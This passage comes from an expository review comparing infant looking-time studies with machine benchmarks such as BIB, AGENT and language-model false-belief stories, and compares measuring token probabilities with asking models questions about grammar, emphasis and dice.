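Later studies have often failed to find the same effect. In *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands* (2018), Powell, Hobbs and colleagues ran two larger versions with infants of about 18 months. In the first, 43 infants looked for 21.0 seconds when the actor reached where she had left the toy and 18.3 seconds when she reached where it really was. On advice from Onishi and Baillargeon, the researchers then replaced a curtain with doors and had a visible second person move the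 toy. In this version, 79 infants looked for 18.1 and 16.5 seconds, respectively. Neither difference was reliable, and both were in the opposite direction to the original effect.

Powell and colleagues suggest that infants may recognise that the actor doesn't know where the toy is without expecting her to look anywhere in particular. Then neither reach would surprise them. But the study had no true-belief condition, so the infants may instead have failed to follow the scene.

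Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate reply that more than 30 published reports support an understanding of false beliefs in children between 6 and 36 months old, and that differences in procedure may explain many of the failures. Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues, in *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, answer that Baillargeon and her former students produced 11 of the 15 looking-time publications. They also note that infants showed the original looking pattern when a toy crane replaced the actor, although adults did not attribute any beliefs to the crane. Either the pattern doesn't depend on belief, or infants attribute beliefs far too freely. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, found that 16-month-olds attributed the first actor's belief to a newcomer who had no reason to share it. This is hard to reconcile with an adult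 understanding, in which beliefs belong to particular people.

A related method records where children look just before someone acts. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known false-belief test of this type with 160 two-year-olds. They found no evidence that the children anticipated the action at all, even though two of the original researchers took part in the replication.

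The largest study, ManyBabies 2, involved many laboratories, and Baillargeon was a co-author. It asked the easier question of whether children's anticipatory looks depend on whether an agent knows where something is. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the looks of 703 adults did differ, but those of 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the ManyBabies projects, lists the toddler result among several that were null or opposite to the prediction.

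ManyBabies 2 tested ignorance instead of false belief, and it didn't measure looking time after the event, so it doesn't refute the watermelon study. But the toddlers were older than Onishi and Baillargeon's infants and had an easier distinction to make. So it's unclear whether a machine that fails a false-belief test lacks something that infants have.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB), which Gandhi and colleagues built for machines, tests expectations about goals but not beliefs. Each episode consists of nine short animations of a flat world seen from above, in which simple shapes represent agents, objects and tools. The preference task copies Woodward's design. In eight familiarization trials, an agent goes to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same place. In the test trial, the objects have swapped places, and the agent takes either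 a new route to its usual object (the expected outcome) or its usual route to the other object (the unexpected outcome). A model gets the pair right if its surprise is higher for the unexpected outcome.

The other four tasks work as follows:

- Multiple agents: surprise should be high if an agent goes to the object it has been avoiding, but not if a new agent goes there.
- Inaccessible goals: an agent's move to the object it usually avoids should be less surprising if walls surround its favourite.
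- Efficiency: when an obstacle disappears, an agent that used to go around it should take the shorter path. If the agent was already making pointless detours during familiarization, another detour should not be surprising.
- Instrumental actions: an agent that has been fetching a key to remove a barrier should stop doing so once the barrier no longer blocks its way to the object.

Gandhi and colleagues trained three main neural networks on 28,000 practice episodes that contain only expected outcomes. In some episodes, an agent chooses between two objects right next to it, and in others it travels to a single object. The preference test requires a model to combine the skills taught separately in these two kinds of episode.

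Two of the networks, BC-MLP and BC-RNN, predict the agent's next move, and Video-RNN predicts the next frame. The two RNNs process the familiarization trials as a sequence. Surprise was the largest prediction error in the test trial, because the mean error consistently gave lower scores. The table gives the percentage of pairs each network got right, where guessing would give 50%. It also includes the scores of a Bayesian model from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022).

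| Task | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
| Multiple agents | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goals | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
| Efficiency, familiar path now too long | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 94.9 |
| Efficiency, paths equal in time | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| Efficiency, rational or irrational agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 96.6 |
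| Instrumental, no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| Instrumental, barrier not in the way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 97.0 |
| Instrumental, barrier sometimes in the way | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 99.7 |

BC-MLP scored 26.3 per cent on preference, which is worse than guessing, so the network must have learned the wrong thing. It predicted that the agent would return to the same place, which is the mistake that Woodward's swap was designed to expose. The two RNNs made little use of the agent's history for the most part, and in about 70 per cent of trials they predicted that the agent would go to the closer object.

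The efficiency scores show that a single comparison can mislead. Video-RNN expected a short path from any agent. It got over 99 per cent of pairs right when it only had to expect the shorter path, which could be mistaken for an understanding of rational action, but it scored 50.1 per cent when it had to distinguish an agent that had always moved efficiently from one that had not. Similarly, the networks expected agents to go straight to the object, which is correct when there is no barrier but not when the agent needs the key.

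*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) compares 11-month-old infants with neural networks on the benchmark's tasks. It reports that the infants expected the agents' actions to be directed towards objects. According to a summary from the AAU, an association of North American research universities, the networks showed no sign of understanding the motives behind the actions. The comparison is uneven because the infants had watched people for almost a year, while the networks in the original study had only the practice episodes. However, infants can be tested without first seeing thousands of animations of moving shapes.

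Not every learning system fails in these ways. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions*, Hein and Diepold applied a video transformer, which uses the same general design as modern language models. Its scores came closer to infants' responses, but Hein and Diepold's analysis of its errors was less favourable.

### A theory of agents written by hand

The Bayesian model does well because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it a theory of how agents behave. For each agent, the model estimates two things from the familiarization trials. One is the probability that the agent will choose each object, and the other is its efficiency, β. The model assumes that the agent picks an object according to its preferences, leaving out any it cannot reach, and then plans a route. The probability of each move a is

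P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / sum over all moves of exp(β × Q)

where Q(a) is minus the total cost of reaching the object after starting with that move. Suppose one move starts a route that costs 5 and the only alternative starts one that costs 7. An agent with β = 1 takes the cheaper route with probability 0.88. If β is 0, it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the cheaper one. An agent that keeps making detours therefore gets a low β, and its next detour is no surprise.

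The model's surprise combines three quantities. Two measure how far its beliefs shift during the test trial, one for the agent's goal and the other for its efficiency. They resemble the KL divergence that Piloto and colleagues used for physical scenes. If the model is 90% sure after eight trials that the agent's goal is its usual object, that probability shifts by about 0.9, to almost 0, when the agent clearly heads for the other object, but by only about 0.1 when it heads for the usual one. The third quantity measures how improbable the observed movement was. Small classifiers, which the researchers tuned on synthetic examples, convert the three quantities into one plausibility rating.

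The model scored about 95 per cent or more on every task, which shows that this theory can produce the judgements the benchmark requires. But the researchers had written in that preferences belong to individual agents, that agents give up on unreachable objects, and that keys open locks. These assumptions are close to what the benchmark tests, so the results don't show how a system could acquire the theory. The model also received the positions of the shapes instead of pixels, although a version that worked out the positions from 3D scenes performed similarly. ADEPT also relied on built-in rules, in its case about physics, and V-JEPA later learned some of the same rules from video.

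### AGENT

Shu and colleagues developed a similar benchmark, *AGENT* (2021), at about the same time. A model first receives one or more videos of an agent's typical behaviour, then a single test video of the same agent. The benchmark has four types of scene.

The goal-preference scenes follow Woodward but also vary how hard each object is to reach. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) explains that both objects may be equally easy to reach in the first videos while one takes more effort in the test, or the other way round. This makes it harder for a model to succeed with a simple rule such as "agents go to the easier object". The action-efficiency scenes test whether the model expects an agent to take a sensible path around walls or gaps in the floor.

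In the scenes about unobserved constraints, part of the first video is hidden, and the test shows the same video with that part revealed. If the agent made a detour, the revealed part should contain an obstacle that explains it. In the cost-reward scenes, a model has to infer how much an agent wants each object from the effort it was willing to make, and use this to predict the agent's next choice.

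BIB and AGENT differ most in how closely their test scenes resemble their training scenes. Gandhi and colleagues say that AGENT's training and test scenes differ only in fairly minor ways, while BIB's test requires a model to combine skills it has practised separately. Networks trained to predict actions do better on AGENT, and Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to the smaller difference between training and test. A good score on AGENT could therefore reflect expectations that hold only in scenes much like those in a model's training. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that BIPaCK, a Bayesian planner with built-in knowledge of agents, also succeeded on AGENT. For AGENT, Shu and colleagues compared models with adults, whereas BIB's tasks were simple enough to try on infants.

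### False beliefs in stories

Neither benchmark tests whether a model expects an agent to act on a false belief, but this is easy to test with text. In one story from *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), David puts some wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. David comes home wanting the wine, and the story stops after "David thinks the wine is in the". In the matched version, David is there when Marta moves the wine. The researchers gave a language model each version and calculated the log-odds of "garage" against "fridge". A positive value means the model expects "garage", which is correct if David missed the move, and a negative value means it expects "fridge", which is correct if he saw it.

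Both versions end with the same words, so any difference must come from the earlier part of the story. Each passage mentions both places twice, and the researchers varied which was mentioned first and which was mentioned last. A model therefore couldn't succeed by counting mentions or by always choosing the place mentioned last. Each of the 12 stories had 16 versions, making 192 passages.

Trott and other researchers wrote these passages for a 2023 study of a single closed model, a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002. The model was somewhat sensitive to what the character knew, but less so than people were. It is no longer available, and results from one model might not hold for others, so the 2026 study used 41 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen families.

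In 14 of the 41 models, the log-odds of the object's old place against its current one reliably depended on whether the character had seen the object move, always in the right direction. Averaged over all the models, the log-odds were 1.5 lower when the character had seen the move. If the logarithms are natural, the odds of the current place against the old one were about 4.5 times as high. The best models were right on 74.5 per cent of passages, and the average was 56.4 per cent. Of the 613 people in the 2023 study, who each completed one passage, 82.7 per cent were right.

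Larger models were more accurate, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights, while neither the amount of training text nor post-training made a reliable difference. But the best score came from a model with 13 billion weights, less than half as many as the largest of the 41 models. Trott and colleagues tested seven more models, most with about 70 billion weights. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, but none scored higher than 73.4 per cent.

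### Ignorance or false belief?

Powell and colleagues' doubt about infants applies to these results too. A model might detect only whether the character knows where the object is. It would predict that he goes there if he knows, and give both places about the same probability if he doesn't. Its log-odds might average −2 when he saw the move and 0 when he didn't. This model would be sensitive to the character's knowledge, like the 14 in the study, but it wouldn't predict that he acts on a false belief.

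Such a model would be right on all the true-belief passages and about half of the false-belief ones, for an overall accuracy of 75 per cent. The best models scored almost exactly that. They may have reached it differently, perhaps with some errors in both conditions, but overall accuracy alone can't show which happened. The people scored 82.7 per cent, which is higher than this strategy would produce.

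The log-odds in the false-belief passages alone are more informative. If their average is clearly positive, after allowing for any general preference for one of the places, that would mean the model expects the character to go to the old place. Looking times can't show this as easily, because an infant with no expectation and one who isn't paying attention may both look equally long at the two events.

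### "Looks for" and "thinks"

Half of the passages ended with a phrase such as "John thinks the book is in the" and half with one such as "John looks for the book in the". The models on average gave a higher probability to the place where the character had left the object with "thinks" than with "looks for", whether or not he had seen it move. GPT-3 had done the same in 2023. Trott and colleagues used this to predict that people would also choose the old place more often after "thinks", and the existing human data showed that they did.

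The likely reason is that "John thinks the book is in the box" weakly suggests that it isn't there, since someone who agreed with John could just say that the book is in the box. This preference for the old place gives the right answer when the character's belief is false and the wrong one when it is true. A test with only false-belief stories ending in "thinks" would therefore give models credit for knowing how people use the verb, which the matched true-belief stories prevent.

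The effect of "thinks" on people was at the 49th percentile of its effects on models, but the effect of the character's knowledge was considerably larger in people than in any of the 41 models. Trott and colleagues also tried to predict people's answers from each model's log-odds. For every model, adding whether the character had seen the move improved the predictions, so the log-odds had not captured everything in the stories that influenced people.

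### Results from direct questions

Post-trained models might do better if asked a question, since developers train them to answer questions. Trott and colleagues tested this with 21 such models by putting the passage in each model's usual chat format and adding a question such as "Where does David think the wine is?" Average accuracy rose from 59.4 to 62 per cent, but the best score still came from the unfinished stories. The researchers also supplied the start of the answer, "David thinks the wine is in the", and measured the same two probabilities as before, so they did not test what the models would have said unaided.

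Studies that use models' own answers, reviewed in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), have reported much higher scores. In one study, GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, and in others it did as well as adults or better. But models also failed after small changes to a story that would hardly trouble a person, such as making an object from a different material.

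These scores can't show whether questions or probabilities measure a model's beliefs more accurately, because they come from different models and stories. GPT-4 was also much stronger than most of the models Trott and colleagues tested. They left out leading closed models, which they think might well do better. None of the open models they tested is newer than early 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

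Some of the models in the review could say what a character believed but struggled to predict what the character would do. Young children may show the opposite pattern. According to Onishi and Baillargeon, most three-year-olds in an earlier type of experiment looked at the right place when an experimenter wondered aloud where a character would search, although children that age usually answer a direct question incorrectly.

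### Are word statistics enough?

A language model trained only on text does everything using only the statistics of words, so a sceptic who explains its success on these tests that way needs to specify which statistics. Trott and colleagues' design rules out the simplest ones, such as how often or how recently each place was mentioned. Memorised answers are also unlikely to explain much. The passages were new in 2023 and the later models could have been trained on them, but a model that had memorised them should have scored above 75 per cent.

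Trott and colleagues ask whether exposure to language could be enough to explain how people reason about beliefs. They treat their models as a measure of what can be learned from text. By that measure, text can account for the effect of "thinks" but not for the full effect of a character's knowledge. The second conclusion is less secure, because a larger model may match people if accuracy keeps rising with size. A match would show that text can be enough to produce the behaviour, but people learn it from far fewer words, and perhaps in another way.

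A less superficial rule, that people look for things where they last saw them, is harder to exclude. Stories contain many examples of this, and a model could have learned the pattern without representing beliefs at all. The rule would give the right answer in all 192 passages, and would also explain the looking times of Onishi and Baillargeon's infants. Hu and colleagues distinguish between matching people's answers and matching the computation that people use to reach them. A model that followed this rule could match people's answers without using the same computation.

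New stories could test whether a model follows the rule or tracks what a person believes. Suppose Marta phones David while he is out to say she has put the wine in the fridge. He last saw it in the garage, but he now believes it is in the fridge. A model that follows the rule should still expect him to look in the garage. If Marta instead lies and says the wine is in the cellar, a model that tracks his belief should expect him to look there, even though the wine has never been there. Hu and colleagues warn that altered stories can also make other demands on a model's reasoning, so interpreting a failure would require a control, such as a story in which Marta makes the same phone call to someone else.

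## Token probabilities compared with answers to questions

Researchers can question a language model as well as measure its expectations, but they can't question an infant or a video predictor. If a model's expectations contain things that its answers leave out, using both methods on the same items should show the difference. With the false-belief stories, adding a question changed the average score by only a few points. Other researchers have compared the methods more thoroughly, first with grammar and later with emphasis and dice, and their results don't all favour measuring expectations over asking questions.

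### One pair of sentences, two methods

A researcher can test whether a model expects "Every child has studied" more than the ungrammatical "Every child have studied" by adding up the surprisals of the tokens in each sentence. The model gets the pair right if the total is lower for the grammatical sentence. To ask the model instead, the researcher gives it both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" Most researchers then compare the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token rather than having the model write a reply. They also repeat the question with the sentences swapped, because many models favour one position.

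Both methods rely on token probabilities, but the first uses the probabilities of the sentences themselves, while the second uses the probabilities of answers to questions about those sentences.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared measuring token probabilities with asking questions. They tested six models, all now long out of date, the strongest of which was a version of GPT-3.5. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two endings ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"), judge whether a single sentence was grammatical, and choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. Measurement did at least as well as asking in nearly every case. The first task favours measurement because models are trained to predict the next word. The grammar tasks are fairer because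 linguists decided which sentences were right.

Asking about two sentences together gave better results than asking about each one alone. The answers matched the measured preferences less closely as the question became less like continuing a text.

At the time, some linguists were citing chatbots' answers as evidence that the models had not learned English grammar. Hu and Levy replied that a wrong answer can't establish this, because the model may have the information in its probabilities but fail to use it when asked. They compared this to linguists' distinction between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does on a given occasion). The linguist Roni Katzir had rejected that distinction for language models. He argued that people can correct a grammatical slip given more time, but that more time would not help a model.

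### Answering as an extra task

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, explain the gap with an idea from developmental psychology. A child can have the ability being tested and still fail because the test also requires something else. An infant, for example, may know where a toy is but be unable to organise a search for it. To say which of two sentences is more grammatical, a model has to process the question, compare the sentences and connect the result to the right number. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, imagine a model trained on text that never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned the same grammar as any other model, but it couldn't answer the question.

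If the extra task causes the gap, it should be a greater obstacle for weaker models. Hu and Frank tested this on 13 base models (models without post-training) with 1 to 70 billion weights. The gap between measuring and asking was smaller in larger models, both for predicting words and for judging grammar. They also tracked one model through its training. Its measured word predictions improved quickly and then levelled off, while its answers about the next word kept improving longer.

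They found a similar pattern when they compared having a model write the solution to a number puzzle with having it choose from a list. The exception was a set of trick problems. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the answer that comes to mind is $3. The larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers, and the gap did not shrink reliably with size. In the Pythia family of models, the gap also stayed about the same at every size on the number puzzles, trick problems and grammar judgments.

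These results fit the extra-task explanation, but they leave another possibility open. Training text contains grammar guides, homework help and arguments about correct usage. A larger model might learn from these how to answer questions about grammar without using the preferences that guide its own writing. Its answers would then match its measured expectations more closely, even though they were not based on them.

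### Do answers come from the model's own probabilities?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for a link between the two. For each pair of sentences, they calculated how strongly a model preferred the first:

- measured preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)
- stated preference = log P("1") − log P("2"), averaged over both orders of presentation, with the numbers exchanged when the order is reversed

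If a model's answers come from its own probabilities, the two should correlate. But they might correlate anyway, because models trained on similar text tend to prefer the same sentences. Song and colleagues therefore compared each model's answers with other models' probabilities as well as its own. The most informative comparison was between models that had the same design but started training from different random weights. If a model reports its own preferences, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the other model's.

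They tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion weights, using eight wordings of the question. For the main analysis, they kept the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed most. They found no sign that a model's answers followed its own probabilities more closely than a very similar model's probabilities. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result. Some of the texts in that experiment were random strings of words, so no right answer could have made the models agree.

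The two methods also agreed less than their accuracy would suggest. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. If each method were right on 85 per cent of pairs, a kappa of 0.25 would mean that they made mostly different mistakes, with the answers right on almost two thirds of the pairs that the probabilities got wrong.

Measuring token probabilities was more accurate than asking in models with fewer than 70 billion weights, but less accurate in larger models. The extra-task explanation doesn't predict the result in larger models. If answering only meant reporting the measured preference while coping with an added difficulty, the answers should at best be as accurate as the measurements.

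Song and colleagues conclude that models use different knowledge to answer questions about language than to produce it. They acknowledge relying on a null result. Only one model family, OLMo, had near-twins, and those had 7 or 13 billion weights, so they couldn't make the closest comparison in the large models that answered best. The twins' probabilities were also so similar that it would have been hard to detect whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than its twin's. The low agreement between the methods is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the twins.

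### Emphasis

If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", it is natural to reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" and odd to reply "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Both sentences are grammatical and have the same words, so only the question determines which is better. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, used 282 such pairs to compare three methods:

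| Method | What the model receives | What the researcher compares |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | The question about Phil | The probabilities of the two replies |
| Forced choice | The question, both replies labelled A and B, and a request to pick the better one | The probabilities of "A" and "B" |
| Yes or no | The question, one reply, and a request to judge if it is acceptable | The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for each reply |

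The pairs covered six uses of emphasis, including its use with the word "only". If Mary's only gifts were two books, one for her teacher and one for a friend, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Pasternak marked the emphasis in eight ways: capital letters, underlining in HTML, and the HTML and Markdown codes for bold, italics and emphasis. Pasternak gave the resulting 2,256 pairs to 17 post-trained models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with between 0.6 billion and 35 billion weights.

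A model might succeed just by expecting emphasis on nouns more than on words like "the". Pasternak checked this by removing the background information, as Baillargeon had removed the box. The larger models still scored slightly above chance, so the pairs contained some bias, but all the models did much better with the background.

Sentence probabilities were above chance in all 17 models. In the smaller models, they were also more accurate than either forced-choice or yes-or-no questions. But each model was tested with two wordings, and in 5 of the 34 combinations forced choice was significantly more accurate than sentence probabilities. Four of those five were in the larger Gemma 4 models, where the difference was large. The three highest scores in the experiment all came from forced choice. The largest Gemma 4 model scored 95.3 and 91.7 per cent, and a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights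 scored 91.3 per cent. Yes-or-no questions were generally less accurate than forced choice.

Pasternak's explanation is that these models rarely add bold or italics to a reply when nothing in the conversation calls for it. Both replies therefore have a low probability for reasons of style, which makes comparing them less reliable. But each reply contains exactly one emphasised word, so a general tendency to avoid emphasis would cancel out, and the explanation works only if that tendency varies with the word. For example, if a bold tag is much less likely in the middle of a reply than near the end, that difference could outweigh the effect of the question about Phil. In forced choice, the text given to the model already contains the emphasis, so it doesn't matter how likely the model is to write it.

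To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with ten random ones, such as `$:#book#:$`, which no model would be likely to write. If style is the problem, scores from sentence probabilities should fall more than scores from forced choice. They did, even after Pasternak adjusted for higher scores having more room to fall. Forced choice was now significantly better in 12 of the 34 combinations. Sentence probabilities still scored above chance in every model, which suggests that the models have learned something about emphasis that isn't tied to familiar markers.

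The prediction was risky and it came true, but style may not be the whole reason. In forced choice, the model receives both sentences, which differ only in where the strange characters are. This alone could help it identify the characters as the thing to judge. Yes-or-no questions also put the emphasis in the model's input, but without the second sentence, and their accuracy fell to about chance with the random markers. Pasternak accepts that seeing the sentences together may be the larger advantage. Adding emphasis to the background text would help separate the explanations, since a bold word in the reply would then match the style of the conversation. If style is the problem, this change should improve the accuracy of sentence probabilities.

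Pasternak also disagrees that questions are a second-rate test if models don't use their own probabilities to answer them. A model interprets input as well as producing output, and it may use different knowledge for each. On this view, sentence probabilities are more like a test of speaking, and questions more like a test of understanding. This complicates violation-of-expectation tests, which treat surprisal as a reaction to an event in a text, much like an infant's reaction to an event on a stage. Surprisal also measures how unlikely the model is to write that text, so it can be high for a sentence that the model processes without difficulty but would rarely produce.

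### A die that favours one face

The grammar and emphasis tests check whether a model ranks two sentences correctly. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, tested whether the probabilities themselves were right. They described a fair die to a model, ended the text with "The die lands on face", and measured the probability it gave each number, which they called its Revealed Belief. They also asked the model a multiple-choice question about the chance of a given face and called its reply the Stated Answer. They did the same with coins and with choices between labelled options, in over 500 variations, on a dozen open models.

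The models nearly always chose the right answer for a single fair die, and many never made an error. But their completions usually favoured the first option, such as face 1 or option A. A base model's largest error in the probability of any face, averaged over dice with different numbers of faces, was between 0.06 and 0.17. On a six-sided die, an error of 0.10 could mean giving one face a probability of 0.27 instead of 0.17. The post-trained versions were no better at this than the base models, and often worse.

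Mentioning an earlier roll made the completions worse in all the base models listed, although the text stated that the earlier roll had no effect on the next one. The errors for a single die rose to between 0.13 and 0.41. The labels for the outcomes also affected the completions. Llama-3-70B was strongly biased toward "Left" when "Left" and "Right" were equally likely, and putting "Right" first did not produce an equally strong bias toward "Right".

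So a model can answer "one in six" and still expect one face more than the others. This doesn't show that it believes the die is loaded, because the measured probabilities are about which number comes next in a text, and a writer who makes up a roll has no reason to choose every face equally often. A model that has learned which numbers writers tend to choose would predict text well but model a die badly. Calling these probabilities "Revealed Belief" treats predictions about text as beliefs about the die.

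The two scores are also on different scales. Mondal and colleagues scored a completion by its largest error on any outcome and an answer by the probability that the model chose a wrong option. The completion score can be small when no outcome is far off, while the answer score is often close to 0 or 1. Comparing the numbers directly therefore means little, though the skew in the completions is clear without that comparison.

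The completions were more accurate than the answers when the text revealed something about the roll, such as that the result was even. The models gave the excluded faces a probability near zero, but their answers often ignored the information. When told that the face was even and greater than two, ten of the eleven models listed chose a wrong probability at least 95 per cent of the time. The completions were off by at most 0.40, and by 0.12 or less in most models. A model only has to rule out some numbers to continue the text sensibly, but it also has to recalculate a fraction to answer the question.

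### Ungrammatical or just odd?

A surprising sentence can be surprising for many reasons. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested whether ungrammatical sentences stand out from the rest. They wrote 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and four variants of each. They then measured how much each variant raised the surprisal in eight models. The table gives their predictions and results for the different kinds of ending:

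| Ending | Problem | Predicted rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold beer | None, but less common | Smallest | No reliable rise |
| cold tears | An odd thing to want | Small | About the same as "water cold" |
| cold laptops | Nobody can drink a laptop | Medium | Largest in all eight models |
| water cold | Ungrammatical | Largest | Well above "cold beer" |

In seven of the eight models, surprisal did not differ reliably between ungrammatical sentences and sentences like the one about tears. In the eighth, the ungrammatical sentences had lower surprisal. The frequency of the final words did not explain the pattern, though word length had some effect in several models.

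Leivada and colleagues conclude that one cannot infer from high surprisal that a sentence is ungrammatical. They compare this to inferring from a look of disgust that a dish has too much salt, when it may have too much oregano. If an experimenter serves only dishes with and without extra salt, disgust will track salt perfectly, but only because the experimenter has removed every other cause. They make the same criticism of studies that use only pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

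Hu and colleagues accept much of this and argue that it is a reason to use such pairs. In their account, the probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to express that message and on how likely they are to make that error in doing so. Roughly,

surprisal of a sentence = surprisal of its message + surprisal of its error

where the second part is close to zero if there is no error. Suppose that one sentence in a thousand contains an error and that there are ten equally likely errors. Writing "water cold" for "cold water" then has a probability of 1 in 10,000, which adds 13.3 bits. If people express a craving for cold laptops 100,000 times less often than one for cold water, the laptop sentence has 16.6 extra bits without any error. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model could have learned the grammar perfectly and still produce the result that Leivada and colleagues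 found.

When both sentences express the same message, the first part cancels and only the error remains. The comparison can mislead if the sentences don't match closely enough. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but people write about someone called "he" far more often than about someone called Cordelia. A model that has learned the rule could therefore still give the second sentence a higher probability. Hu and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2, which assigned higher surprisal to "The moons emerge" than to "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

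The researchers tested the account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As it predicts, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the correlation was weaker when their meanings differed more. Models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80 per cent of matched pairs. The researchers also measured separation across all the sentences, as the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, and it was never above 75 per cent. The two percentages are directly comparable, so matching gained at least about five points, a smaller improvement than the paper's contrast between "poor" separation and "high" accuracy suggests.

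One way to make unmatched sentences more comparable is to adjust for word frequency and length. The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) does this by subtracting the log-probability that each word would have without any context:

SLOR = average over words of [log p(word, given the preceding text) − log p(word)]

Under SLOR, a rare name such as "Cordelia" counts against a sentence only to the extent that it is less likely there than in text generally. SLOR and the plain average separated the sentences better than total probability did, but neither separated them well. The plain average adjusts only for length. SLOR also adjusts for how common the words are, but it can't adjust for an improbable message made of common words.

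The objection by Leivada and colleagues therefore holds for single sentences and for comparisons between different kinds of sentence. It doesn't undermine matched pairs, because a violation-of-expectation test can work even if things other than violations cause the same reaction. Infants also look longer at things for many reasons, so Baillargeon needed the control without a box. But this defence depends entirely on how well the experimenter has matched the pair, and sentences that differ by even one word never express quite the same message.

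### Ratings instead of choices

Katz's rating scales fall between measuring token probabilities and asking questions, because they use the surprisal of every possible answer to a question. They can reveal uncertainty that a single answer would not show. For "Students who study more tend to get better grades", the least surprising rating of how causal the statement is fell near the middle of the scale, and for some models every rating was almost equally surprising. But a model can strongly favor one rating and still be wrong, as when the smallest model rated a software "bug" as having nothing to do with technology.

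Katz also tested models on 30 pairs of literal and figurative passages that shared their main phrases. In one pair, the figurative passage had words that "hung in the air" between two people, and the literal one had a banner that did. Katz took the most probable rating of how metaphorical each passage was as the model's answer, and counted a pair as correct if the figurative passage was rated higher. On a five-point scale, a base model with 14 billion weights was right on 95 per cent of pairs and its post-trained version on 67 per cent. Katz suggests that post-training may distort the probabilities.

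That may be true, but on a nine-point scale the same models scored 70 and 68 per cent, so the difference nearly disappeared. The scoring also counts ties as failures. On a five-point scale, a model that picked ratings at random would tie on a fifth of the pairs and score 40 per cent, not the 50 per cent that Katz gives as chance. Averaging the ratings, weighted by their probabilities, would break most ties and use information from the whole curve instead of only its lowest point.

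### When each method does better

Measuring token probabilities works better than asking questions when the model is small or has had no post-training, and the rule is one that ordinary text follows, such as the agreement between "child" and "has". A wrong answer is then weak evidence that the model hasn't learned the rule. The advantage also depends on closely matching the sentences being compared, as the examples about Cordelia and the laptops show.

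In larger models, asking works better than measuring token probabilities when the text is of a kind the models would rarely write, such as text with random emphasis markers. It also works better when the question is about the world but the probabilities reflect what people write, as with dice. A researcher who measured only completions would conclude that most models know little about fair dice, although the models can state the odds correctly.

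Neither a model's size nor the subject being tested determines on its own which method works better. Forced choice beat sentence probabilities in a Gemma 4 model with 12 billion weights, while Song and colleagues found that asking about grammar worked better only at about 70 billion. Gemma 4 is more than a year newer than the models they tested, and newer models may be better at answering questions for their size. Researchers can't extend the comparison to the leading closed models, because they can't measure the probabilities of whole sentences in them.

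When the methods disagree, a researcher can look for the cause by changing one condition at a time. If a model fails only when asked, a simpler question or a choice between two options may close the gap, which would suggest that the extra task of answering a question caused it. If the model fails only when its token probabilities are measured, the researcher can try more common words, a more familiar style or a closer match between the sentences. A gap that remains after all these changes would be more interesting, but the studies here would not explain it. They used subjects such as grammar and dice, where developers have little reason to train a model to give a particular answer, so they show how answers go wrong through lack of skill, not how post-training might make them misleading.

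## How a language model registers unexpected events in text

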